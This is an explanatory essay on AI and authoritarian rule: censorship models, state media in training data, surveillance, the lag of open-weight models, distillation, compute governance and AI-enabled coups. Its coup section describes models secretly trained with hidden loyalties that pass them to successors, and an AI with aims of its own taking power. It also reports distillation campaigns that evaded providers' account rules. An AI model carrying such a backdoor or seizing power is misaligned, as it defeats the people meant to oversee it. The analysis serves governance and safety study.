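Most dictatorships today leave many prices to the market, but their rulers still need to know what officials are doing and what citizens think. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI won't solve this problem, because officials distort any data that affects their careers. China long promoted local officials whose regions grew quickly, and many of them manipulated the growth figures. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics,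 and the villagers later fell back into poverty.

China's early response to COVID-19 shows that better technology does not necessarily help. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When the new virus appeared in Wuhan, local authorities bypassed it, punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings had ended.

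Machine learning can make such distortions worse. Suppose police distrust an ethnic minority and arrest its members more often. A system trained on arrest records will rate that minority as more dangerous. Police will then watch it more closely and make more arrests, which will appear to confirm the rating. This happens in democracies too, but there the people affected can protest, sue or talk to journalists. In a dictatorship, the error is more likely to persist because officials share the distrust behind it and critics risk punishment.

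Farrell and colleagues based this argument on examples and reasoning, and one of them later described its boldest statements as "plausibility claims". The argument also leaves out some ways to catch dishonest officials. A central government could check local growth figures against satellite images or electricity records, and AI would make that cheaper.

### Repression and the accuracy of censorship

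Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested a similar argument with data. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. He scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, which let him approximate the methods that real censors use. He then examined what makes AI more or less accurate at censorship:

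| Condition | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| More censorship and repression beforehand | Accuracy falls |
| A political crisis | Accuracy falls further |
| More training data from censored Chinese platforms | Almost no improvement |
| Training data from Chinese-language posts on Twitter | Significant improvement |

A censorship model learns from what people write, and repression changes what they write. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Under heavy repression, people avoid the most sensitive subjects or disguise them with puns, so the training data contains few clear examples of what the model is supposed to detect. In a crisis, people start to say what they had been holding back, and the model has to classify language that was rare in its training data. Collecting more posts from the same platforms adds little because the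 sensitive ones are missing from those too.

Twitter helped because its users could write about the same subjects without Chinese censorship. Authoritarian governments can therefore use free speech in other countries to improve censorship in their own. The improvement is only partial, because people who write freely abroad use different words from people trying to get past a censor. General-purpose language models may already have some of this advantage, since they learn from text written all over the world.

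Yang's results are good evidence that repression weakens this kind of AI, but they cover only censorship in one country. Censorship can also be effective when it is less accurate. In a crisis, a government willing to annoy many loyal citizens can delete every post on a subject or shut down the internet.

### How censors use AI in practice

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how far Chinese platforms have automated censorship. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, far too many for human reviewers alone to monitor, so platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photographs and videos. After a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150 in September 2025, one WeChat user joked about "immortality" in a private message to a colleague. The message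 disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it.

Human censors still make the final decision in unclear cases. People keep inventing new code words, and during the 2022 protests against COVID restrictions they held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. It is also unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, cites an estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. He hopes that censorship will fail, but the continued use of human reviewers supports his view that AI alone is not enough.

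Chatbots may be easier to control than social media, because most people use only a few of them. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before they release a chatbot to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36% and Ernie Bot 32%. Models from outside China refused less than 3% of the time. ChatGLM, a Chinese model that predates the rules, refused 10% of the time.

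Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology cannot explain all of the gap on sensitive ones. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that the rules caused the refusals.

### Can state media influence models abroad?

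Censorship and propaganda in authoritarian states also affect the output of AI models built in democracies, because developers there train on web text that includes material from those states. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe this effect, and also how text from free countries helps authoritarian governments build better tools for repression.

In an early test, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia that follows government censorship, with embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in China. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The two sets of embeddings linked words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives. Baidu Baike is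 also far larger, with over 27 million entries to Chinese Wikipedia's 1.3 million, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024).

The strongest evidence comes from six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

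The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on this material. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. This experiment is the best evidence that state media can cause the change. The researchers also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models tended to answer more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is a correlation, and other differences between countries might explain part of it.

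State media may have an especially strong influence on AI models in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China has heavily repressed. Models that search the web can repeat state media without training on it. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that, across 16 countries, AI systems questioned in the national language cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic.

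A government can influence foreign models by publishing a lot, even if it owns no chips. This may help it stay in power, but it could also make governing harder, because an official who asks a model why people are angry may get the government's own propaganda back.

### Surveillance does not need honest reports

Harari's argument is much stronger for surveillance than for economic planning. Cameras and phone records show where people went and whom they met, without relying on anyone to report honestly. Police who want to arrest a protest's organisers don't need to know, as economic planners do, what millions of people want or what every shop should stock. This fits what Beraja and colleagues found, which is that police purchases of face recognition reduced the effect of weather on unrest.

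AI may also reduce a ruler's dependence on informers and police officers, who have motives of their own. Roberts makes this point in an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex (Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*). An informer, unlike a camera, may settle a private grudge or protect a friend.

Even so, it is hard to find opponents in a large population when there are very few of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If the system is 99% accurate, it finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The first row below is their example, and the others change its assumptions:

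| People scanned | Real threats | Accuracy | Threats found | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 |
| 1,000 known activists | 100 | 99% | 99 | 9 |

A more accurate system would change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more processing power cannot. Their better argument is that such accuracy is hard to reach, because people change their behaviour once they know what the system detects. They also accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect. This matters because a government that watches only people with a history of protest has far fewer false alarms, as the last row shows, although it will miss anyone new to politics.

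False alarms may not bother a dictatorship much. Jennifer Pan has found that Chinese officials will accept wrongly accusing many people to avoid missing a real opponent. The danger for the government is angering too many people at once. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Phones and databases had made control easier, but local officials could still misuse the system for their own purposes.

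Iran is a harder test because the unrest was much larger. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying the code. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence rather than surveillance.

### Will rulers act on bad news?

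Even accurate information is of little use if a ruler ignores it or punishes whoever brings it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes losing power more dangerous. The dictator therefore chooses advisers more for loyalty than for competence, and these advisers are more likely to let a mistake go ahead.

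An AI adviser might break this cycle because it has no career to protect, but its developers have careers to protect, and in China they must follow rules about what a public chatbot may say. The government could keep an uncensored model for its own use, much as some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, but this would give leaders better advice only if they wanted to hear it.

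China's "zero COVID" policy shows how hard it is to tell whether a government lacks information or the will to act on it. For nearly three years, the Chinese government tracked infections and people's movements in great detail and kept strict controls in place. It lifted most of these controls on 7 December 2022, soon after protests spread across the country. Leaders may not have known how angry people were, or they may have known and hoped the anger would pass.

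### Could AI make dictatorships permanent?

In 2026, the debate shifted from whether AI helps dictators to whether it could make them impossible to remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that today's dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", which machines might not have.

Most of the evidence against Harari does not apply to this argument. A government with biased data and poor censorship could still survive if machines did the work of soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Iran's government needed armed men to do that work in January 2026, and a mutiny could have brought it down. But Amodei is concerned about future systems, and no dictatorship has yet replaced its security forces with machines.

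Pan and Roberts are less pessimistic than Amodei. Pan points out that China already had mass surveillance before generative AI, so the technology may change less than people expect. Both compare AI with social media, which many people expected to spread democracy but governments later learned to use for repression. Roberts expects a long contest in which each side adapts to the other. She suggests that AI could do some of the work of civil society groups that China has suppressed, such as searching millions of government documents for evidence of corruption. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* reports that protests over unpaid wages and land seizures continue in China despite its surveillance.

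How much AI helps a centralised government depends largely on who controls the models. Pan notes that a dictatorship that relies on Chinese or US systems could lose them if the supplier cut off access. Open-weight models remove that risk for the government, but they also let its opponents download them and strip out some of the censorship.

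## Can developers without large clusters keep up?

An open-weight model is only as good as its developer could make it, and most developers of these models have far less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Matching last year's best models is getting cheaper all the time, but advancing the frontier takes new experiments, which developers with large clusters can run many more of.

The growth rates for training costs and efficiency suggest how far behind a smaller developer should be. If the largest runs cost 2.4 times as much each year, and each dollar buys 4.05 times as much effective computation, the leader's effective compute grows about 9.7-fold a year. A follower with the same methods but less money then trails by:

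lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(9.7)

A follower with a third of the leader's budget lags by about six months, one with a tenth by 12 months, and one with a thirtieth by 18 months. This assumes that the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's and that new methods reach the follower immediately.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most measured lags are shorter than that. They compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service that the developer or its partners run. The table draws on Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and an analysis of 17 benchmarks called *How far behind are open models?*

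| Test | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General index, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

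Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. In early December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November and then grew by a day every day, so any single figure depends heavily on the date of measurement.

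The choice of test matters even more. The questions in private benchmarks are secret, which makes it hard for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident. Open-weight models show a longer lag on these tests, which suggests that public benchmarks overstate their abilities, although the private ones may also cover harder skills. A general index can also hide a weakness in one area, such as cybersecurity.

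A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task, timed by human experts, an AI model can complete. The length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can complete tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the leaders improved twice as fast, the same difference in ability would amount to a lag of only 2.2 months, so a shorter lag does not prove that followers are catching up.

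These measures cover only released models. If a leading developer uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, a public lag of three months means an actual lag of five. Open-weight developers also test their models before release, which offsets some of this difference. But a leading developer can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so it has more reason to delay releasing it. The true gap is probably larger than the public one, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

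The lag may also grow. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that their lag could increase from 3–6 months to nine months if they could no longer train on US models' answers, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). This internal estimate is reported second-hand and assumes a complete cut-off, which has not happened.

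### Learning what works

The cheapest way to catch up is to learn from other people's experiments. Followers can read papers, hear rumours, study how a model behaves, or just find out that something is possible. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that models could solve much harder problems by reasoning at length, although OpenAI kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with the open-weight model R1 and published a paper on how it trained R1.

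If borrowing ideas saves a lot of research, developers that follow the leaders should be able to put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs than the leaders do. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern at MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai, which spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share therefore fits the prediction, but Z.ai's barely does.

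Even MiniMax's figure is uncertain, because much of it comes from Hailuo 02, a video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Denain and Wu think three companies, with such wide margins of error, are too few to settle the question. A follower might also spend its savings on its own experiments, which would hide the effect.

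The totals are more informative than the shares. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third as much on research compute as OpenAI had in 2024, so the formula above gives a lag of about 17 months. Yet its GLM-5.3 model trails by only 6–7 months in cybersecurity, where it is the best open-weight model. The spending figures are more than a year old, and Z.ai's budget may have grown faster than OpenAI's since then, but Z.ai has probably benefited from more than its own compute.

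A follower can skip some experiments by borrowing the leader's ideas, but it still has to pay for its own training run. It also can't copy a discovery that the leader has kept secret and not yet used in a product.

### DeepSeek's efficiency in hindsight

DeepSeek's V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025, persuaded many people that frontier AI no longer needed large clusters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about:

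6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days. This was less than a tenth of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million.

Many news reports treated this figure as the cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The company also had many more chips than it used for the training run. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, many of them weaker versions that Nvidia made for China.

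DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but others had reached similar performance first. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, V3 scored 94.1 on a combined set of tests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older, scored 95.5. DeepSeek may also have had help from US models. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) state in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that DeepSeek used those models' answers to train both V3 and R1.

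### What distillation can and cannot copy

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

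Distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing systems, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around these rules, many of them through companies that resell access.

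MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic found. Most were about programming and using software tools. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of that version's release. Anthropic linked the accounts to MiniMax through technical records and the company's public product plans. Anthropic has an interest in the matter as a competitor and as a supporter of export controls.

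Distillation is attractive because it can cheaply replace some of the most expensive parts of post-training, such as worked examples from experts and long trial and error on hard tasks. As a rough estimate, if each of the 13 million exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 130 billion tokens, which would cost about $2 million at $15 per million. But 130 billion tokens is less than 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, so distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training.

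Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for compute, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. Developers also can't copy a skill until a leading model has it and they can access that model. Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

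People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The DeepSeek estimate fits the second view somewhat better. If losing distillation would add three to six months to the lag, distillation matters a great deal, but Chinese developers could still build models close to the frontier without it.

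The answer also affects what would happen if US developers slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes abilities that Chinese developers build themselves from those they get from the US. Only the abilities they build themselves would keep growing at the same rate if US developers paused.

### The crackdown in late 2026

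Distillation campaigns grew much larger during 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a US radio station. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The main response so far has been technical. In October Anthropic strengthened the separation between its models and stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. By mid-October the US government had not put any of the developers on its export blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Members of both parties have since proposed federal guidance on preventing the practice (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan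 bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalising companies that do it illicitly.

These safeguards may already be working. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new defences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new US limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further, and Moonshot expects that losing its overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to at least a year. Because the two restrictions arrived within weeks of each other, it will be hard to tell which one causes any future slowdown.

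Stopping distillation completely looks unlikely. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation hidden among ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

### Starting from someone else's model

A developer can avoid pre-training by starting with an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Kimi. This costs far less than building a model from scratch and is often the best choice for a company that needs one particular skill. But the developer depends on someone else to keep releasing strong models. It also can't easily rebuild or correct the original, because the weights usually come without the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included full information about the data used to train them.

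Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, says open-weight models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), it later suggested that closed developers could pull further ahead by training directly on their users' feedback.

However, compute alone doesn't put a developer ahead. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot can use, but in early December its Ergo model, the best open-weight model from a US company, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

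### Training across scattered machines

Developers without a large cluster could instead combine many small ones over the internet, but ordinary training requires the clusters to exchange corrections after every batch of text. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at four bytes each, the corrections total 40 gigabytes, which take 320 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each batch takes 20 seconds to compute, the chips are idle 94% of the time.

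In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips at separate sites exchange updates much less often than in standard training.

1. Every worker starts with the same copy of the model and receives its own share of the text.
2. It trains alone for hundreds of batches, so the copies gradually drift apart.
3. It sends the others the total change in its parameters.
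4. The workers average these changes, update the shared model and start again from there.

Exchanging updates every 500 batches instead of after every batch cuts traffic 500-fold. In DeepMind's tests with eight workers and small models, the results were about as good as with ordinary training. Later projects also compressed the updates. If the workers in the example exchange one byte per parameter every 100 batches, they work for 2,000 seconds and then spend 80 seconds sending 10 gigabytes, so idle time falls to about 4%.

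Prime Intellect, a US start-up, used a similar method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. The largest completed run as of March 2026 was Covenant-72B, which had 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about eight times as much compute as Prime Intellect's run but only a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1,000 times this amount.

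More volunteers would not easily close that gap. In the simplest version of the method, every worker holds a complete copy of the model, and training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs 1.15 terabytes, the memory of about 15 H100s, which rules out home computers. Spreading training across many sites also saves money on networks and large buildings but not on chips, and a frontier run still needs tens of thousands of H100s.

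The method suits post-training better, because workers can attempt practice tasks separately and send back only the results. But post-training needs a strong model to start from. Large companies can benefit too, since exchanging updates less often would make it easier to train one model across several of their own data centres.

### Do efficiency gains help the rich more?

Most efficiency gains also help developers with large clusters. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that better algorithms let more developers reach a given level of ability, but also let those with the most compute reach a higher level than before. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a company with ten times as many chips as a rival still has ten times as much effective compute.

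Some improvements in training methods help large developers more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2025 that most of the measured gains in training efficiency since 2012 came from changes that work better at larger scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, small developers have gained less than the threefold yearly improvement usually estimated.

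Because of the diminishing returns in the scaling formula, a new method that helps all developers equally can narrow the gap between them. If it triples everyone's effective compute, the error that training can remove falls by about 18% for large and small developers alike, so the difference in error between them also shrinks by about 18%. But even a small difference in error could determine whether an agent finishes a long task.

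Who gains more therefore depends on the work. Once a model sorts invoices well enough, a company using it for that task gains more from a lower price than from better performance. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed one on a general index, at 60% of the price. Efficiency helps smaller developers most in this kind of market. In cyber defence or scientific research, being first can matter far more than a low price, and large clusters keep their advantage.

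### What a download does not include

Anyone can download a model with open weights, but they still need the chips to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, so one copy needs at least 18 H100s, without counting the memory for users' conversations. At $2.50 an hour each, those 18 chips cost about $390,000 a year.

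One copy of a model can serve many people at once, but a popular service needs many copies. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that it was using an average of about 1,800 H800 chips to serve V3 and R1, almost as many as it had used to train V3. Each group of eight chips generated about 14,800 tokens a second. At that rate, 10,000 agents each generating 50 tokens a second would need about 270 chips, and a million agents would need about 27,000, not counting the chips that process their prompts. A university or start-up might manage 270 chips, but 27,000 is more than ten times the number used to train V3.

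## Does concentration make AI easier to govern or easier to abuse?

Open-weight models spread quickly, but only an organisation with a large cluster can train a frontier model or run millions of copies of one. Governments therefore have only a few clusters to inspect. The people who control those clusters could also gain a great deal of power, and the danger depends on whether anyone can stop them from misusing it.

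### The case for governing AI through chips

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to regulate, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, partly because nobody can copy a chip. They compare compute with uranium, another physical input to a technology with both safe and dangerous uses. They give four reasons why rules on chips could work, and most still hold:

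| Property | The argument in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Frontier training needs large data centres that use a lot of power | True of the biggest sites, but smuggled chips are hard to trace |
| Excludable | Owners can refuse to sell or rent chips, or cut off a user | True of large clusters, with some evasion |
| Quantifiable | Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform | True, but training compute is a poorer guide to what a model can do |
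| Made by few firms | One company makes most advanced AI chips, and one makes the machines they require | Still true, though China is building a separate supply chain |

A government could use these properties to make cloud companies report their largest customers, or to cut off a developer that broke safety rules. More speculatively, chipmakers could design chips that start a very large training run only after several parties approve it. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks that need more than one person to open.

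Regulators would find models much harder to control after training. A model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. He adds that a government could never be sure a rival had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

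### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Most rules of this kind apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order, and California then used the same figure in a 2025 law.

Better training methods undermine such limits. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today, and each year developers need g times less compute for the same ability. After t years, it takes:

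10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

Barnett reports estimates of g from 3 to 60. If chips run at 35% of their rated speed, the position after three years would be:

| Yearly gain (g) | Compute needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 4 months on 1,000 H100s |
| 10 | 10²³ FLOP | about 33 days on 100 H100s |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about 15 days on one H100 |

The fastest rate seems unlikely to last for three years. But even at the slowest rate, renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost only about $6 million, which many companies could afford.

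Developers can also improve a model without much more training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, using more compute when the model runs, and further training on a narrow subject, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training limits are still useful for deciding which models to examine, but are not enough on their own.

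Smuggling is a more direct problem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought about ten times as many chips into China as are needed to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within nine months. For such a run, one organisation would still have to gather and link the chips, which would be hard to hide.

Because of these weaknesses, chip rules are better suited to supervising a few powerful companies than to keeping dangerous knowledge secret. A government can keep raising its computing limit and still watch the most advanced developers, because the frontier keeps moving to larger clusters. But to keep a particular ability from spreading, it has to lower the limit every year and inspect more and more people.

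Strong enforcement would also concentrate power. Barnett's plan would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and restrict some AI research. An agency that could stop any large training run might use that power to protect the public or to help the government's friends. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments could use compute controls to "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the limits at least once a year, protecting whistleblowers and letting courts review decisions.

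### A workforce that does not refuse orders

Seizing or abusing power usually takes the cooperation of many people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research that treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which soldiers decide whether to obey partly by guessing what other soldiers will do. A leader with enough obedient machines would not need that cooperation.

At the speed DeepSeek reported for its own models, a cluster of 100,000 chips could run about 3.7 million agents, or 370,000 if the model needed ten times as much computation. For comparison, the US federal government employs roughly two million civilians. The comparison is loose because agents still make mistakes that employees would not, and much government work must be done in person.

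The best-known account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview. The paper identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier:

- **Personal loyalty.** Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them instead of the law.
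- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone at a developer secretly trains a model to serve them. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, and the army later buys one of them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people can use the most capable models for planning, hacking or weapons design before anyone else can.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson describes three routes from there to power. Plotters could take over the existing armed forces, or build up enough economic and military strength of their own to overthrow the government. An elected leader could also remove the checks on their power one by one, as has happened in several democracies without AI.

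The paper's safeguards are meant to restore the need for other people's consent. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the order comes from the chief executive. Independent auditors would check for hidden loyalties in the models. Companies would keep records of how their staff use the most capable models, and give several outside bodies access to similar abilities. Armies would buy AI from more than one developer, so no single person could command all of it.

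### How convincing is the coup argument?

Until robots can hold streets and arrest judges, anyone planning a coup will need armed people, who may refuse. This makes a sudden coup by a company less plausible than one by a government that already has an army. The need for armed people is less of an obstacle to a gradual takeover, since an elected leader who replaces officials with AI does not need robots. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also considers gradual consolidation probably more plausible than a coup. Under gradual consolidation, officials would still sign the decisions, but AI systems would determine their options.

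Competition is another obstacle for a plotter. Open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, so the plotter's opponents could soon have similar tools. But they would have far fewer chips to run them on, and open-weight models could fall further behind if a leading developer used its own models to speed up research.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI, because few people would be left to check what it was doing, and a system with aims of its own could take power from the plotters. That risk should discourage careful plotters, but not those who are sure the system is loyal.

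The safeguards have problems too. A model that obeys the law gives little protection once a leader has changed the law or appointed the judges who interpret it. If a model instead refuses orders it classifies as illegitimate, it could also obstruct an elected government in an emergency. Whoever decides in advance what the model will refuse also gains power.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a reasonable standard for this debate. Concentration alone does not prove that a disaster will follow, so anyone who predicts one must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Recent disputes between governments and AI companies give some idea of how well those means work.

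### How Washington directs AI companies

The US government's clearest means of control is the export licence. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The deal shows that officials can use a security rule for other purposes, such as raising money.

Buying AI gives the government only limited control over it. In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful military uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the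 Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

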